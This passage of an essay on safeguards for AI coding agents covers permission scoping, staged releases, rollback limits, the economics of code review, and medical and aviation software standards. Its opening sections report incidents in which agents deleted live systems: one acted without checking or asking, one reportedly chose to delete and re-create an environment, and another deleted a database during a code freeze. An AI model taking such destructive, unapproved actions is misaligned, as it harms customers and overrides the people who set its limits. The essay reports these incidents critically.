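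The model wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only staging and went ahead without checking or asking. Several missing safeguards let this error cause serious damage. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once, although its website gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. The backups that Crane could see were on the deleted volume, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

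Railway later recovered the data from backups it keeps elsewhere. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab says the interface now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletions of backups. He says narrower tokens already existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious, and that Railway would revisit this. But Crane says tokens had no such limits.

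Accounts of an earlier incident at Amazon conflict more sharply. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that the service was down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro work on a problem without intervening. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the report said Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

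Both explanations can be true. If the report is right, deleting the environment was a bad way to solve the problem, and only an account with excessive permissions could have done it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory before a person or agent gets access to production.

In both cases the agent was trying to fix a fault and acted directly on a live system. Neither deletion was a proposed code change, so requiring a person to read every pull request would not have stopped it. Written instructions aren't enough either. Crane's project had explicit safety rules for the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze in July 2025. It was able to do so because the freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced.

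### Limiting harm without reading the code

The most dependable protection against such deletions is to give the agent no way to carry them out. An agent that repairs a staging system should have a token that works only there, and the production tokens should not be in files it can read. A hosting service can hold the actions an agent does need to take until someone approves them, or delay them long enough for someone to cancel.

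A program with the right permissions can still do the wrong thing, so faulty code needs other safeguards. One is a staged release, in which a team sends a small part of its traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Monitoring software compares the two versions. If the new one fails more often or runs more slowly, an automatic rollback returns all the traffic to the old one. Otherwise the new version's share grows in steps until it receives all the traffic.

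Suppose a service handles 600,000 requests an hour, of which 0.1% normally fail, and a new version breaks 5% of requests. If the new version receives 1% of traffic for ten minutes, it handles 1,000 requests and about 50 fail, where the team would expect one. The monitor detects the increase and rolls the change back. Releasing to everyone at once would have caused about 5,000 failures in the same ten minutes.

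The method works much less well for rare faults. If the new version breaks one request in 100,000, the trial has only about a 1% chance of including a failure. After full release, the fault will break six requests an hour, which are hard to notice among the usual 600 failures. The regressions that users found after the Bun port came from both rare and common cases.

Monitoring also misses faults that don't look like failures. The patch that gave the sofa away would reduce crashes, so a monitor that tracked only crashes would record an improvement. To catch that fault, the shop would have to monitor something closer to what it cares about, such as whether the bill matches the items leaving the warehouse.

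A rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code did. Suppose a new version stores prices in pence where the old one used pounds. After a rollback, the old code will read 1,250 pence as £1,250. The team can restore a backup, but then it loses every order placed since the backup, and if the fault went unnoticed for two months, recent backups will contain the wrong prices too. A rollback also can't retrieve customer records that someone has copied, recall a payment that has left the bank, or reverse an overdose. Teams therefore have to check changes that could do such things before releasing them.

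### When a review is worth its cost

The break-even rule behind Monperrus's argument can now take these safeguards into account. Under that rule, a review pays when its cost is less than q × L, where q is the chance that it catches a harmful defect and L is the average loss from one. A $60 review with a 1% chance of catching a harmful defect therefore breaks even at a loss of $6,000. With invented but plausible losses, the same review has very different value for different programs:

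| Change | Average loss from a harmful defect | Expected saving from one review |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dashboard | $1,000 | $10 |
| Shop's billing program | $20,000 | $200 |
| Drug-infusion pump | $10,000,000 | $100,000 |

Reading the dashboard change wastes $50. For the pump, the review would still pay if the chance of catching something were one in 100,000.

Nobody has measured q well. In a study by Sadowski and colleagues, Google developers reported that reviews found a bug in two of 44 cases. If that rate held everywhere, a $60 review would pay for itself if the average bug cost more than about $1,300, but the bugs found at Google weren't necessarily harmful.

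Other checks make a human review less valuable. The best AI reviewer in Shen and colleagues' test stopped 55% of wrong changes, which would leave fewer for a person to find. If the AI's misses are unrelated to the person's, q falls from 1% to 0.45% and the break-even loss rises to about $13,300. If they tend to miss the same changes, the break-even loss is higher still.

Staged release lowers L, the loss from a fault. Suppose a fault would cost $500,000 if it reached all users. If a monitor stops it while only 1% of them have the new version, the loss is about $5,000, and the $60 review no longer pays for itself. Staged release limits the loss this way only when the harm grows with the number of users affected and someone notices the fault in time. A flaw that lets an attacker copy the whole customer database can cost as much at 1% of traffic as at full release.

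A team can also badly underestimate the average loss, because rare disasters may account for most of it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful defects cost $500 each and the other one costs $10 million. The average is then about $10,500, which justifies the $60 review. But a team that has seen a few hundred such defects has probably met only the $500 kind, so even with accurate records it will conclude that review is a waste of money.

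### Software that can injure people

Teams that build safety-critical software must follow standards rather than make this calculation themselves. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, sorts software into three classes by the injury that a failure could lead to. The highest class covers death and serious injury. A manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail when it assigns the class. Evidence that an agent seldom makes mistakes therefore can't move an infusion pump's software into a lower class, even though it reduces the value of review in the break-even rule.

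For the higher classes, the manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for each software unit and check that the unit meets them. It must also link requirements to tests, and change the software only in response to an approved request. The standard doesn't require a person to read every line, but a team that merged an agent's changes without records of these steps wouldn't comply.

DO-178C, the corresponding standard for aircraft, is stricter about code. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, someone other than the author must check that the source code meets its detailed requirements, and tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the one-line leap-year function, testing the years 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 is enough to show this.

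A wrong patch can still pass tests that achieve this kind of coverage. Fix A, which treats 1900 as a special case, has simpler conditions, and the years 1900, 2023 and 2024 cover all of them. It passes all three tests but is wrong for 2100. The standard therefore also requires a link from every piece of code to a requirement. The calendar rule doesn't mention 1900, so a person checking those links would have reason to question the special case.

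DO-178C allows a tool to do this checking in place of a person. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the company has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it dependably meets its written requirements. That would be very hard for an AI reviewer, because nobody can write down which defects it will find. A small proof checker is a much better candidate, and a supplement to the standard, DO-333, already lets companies use formal proofs in place of some tests.
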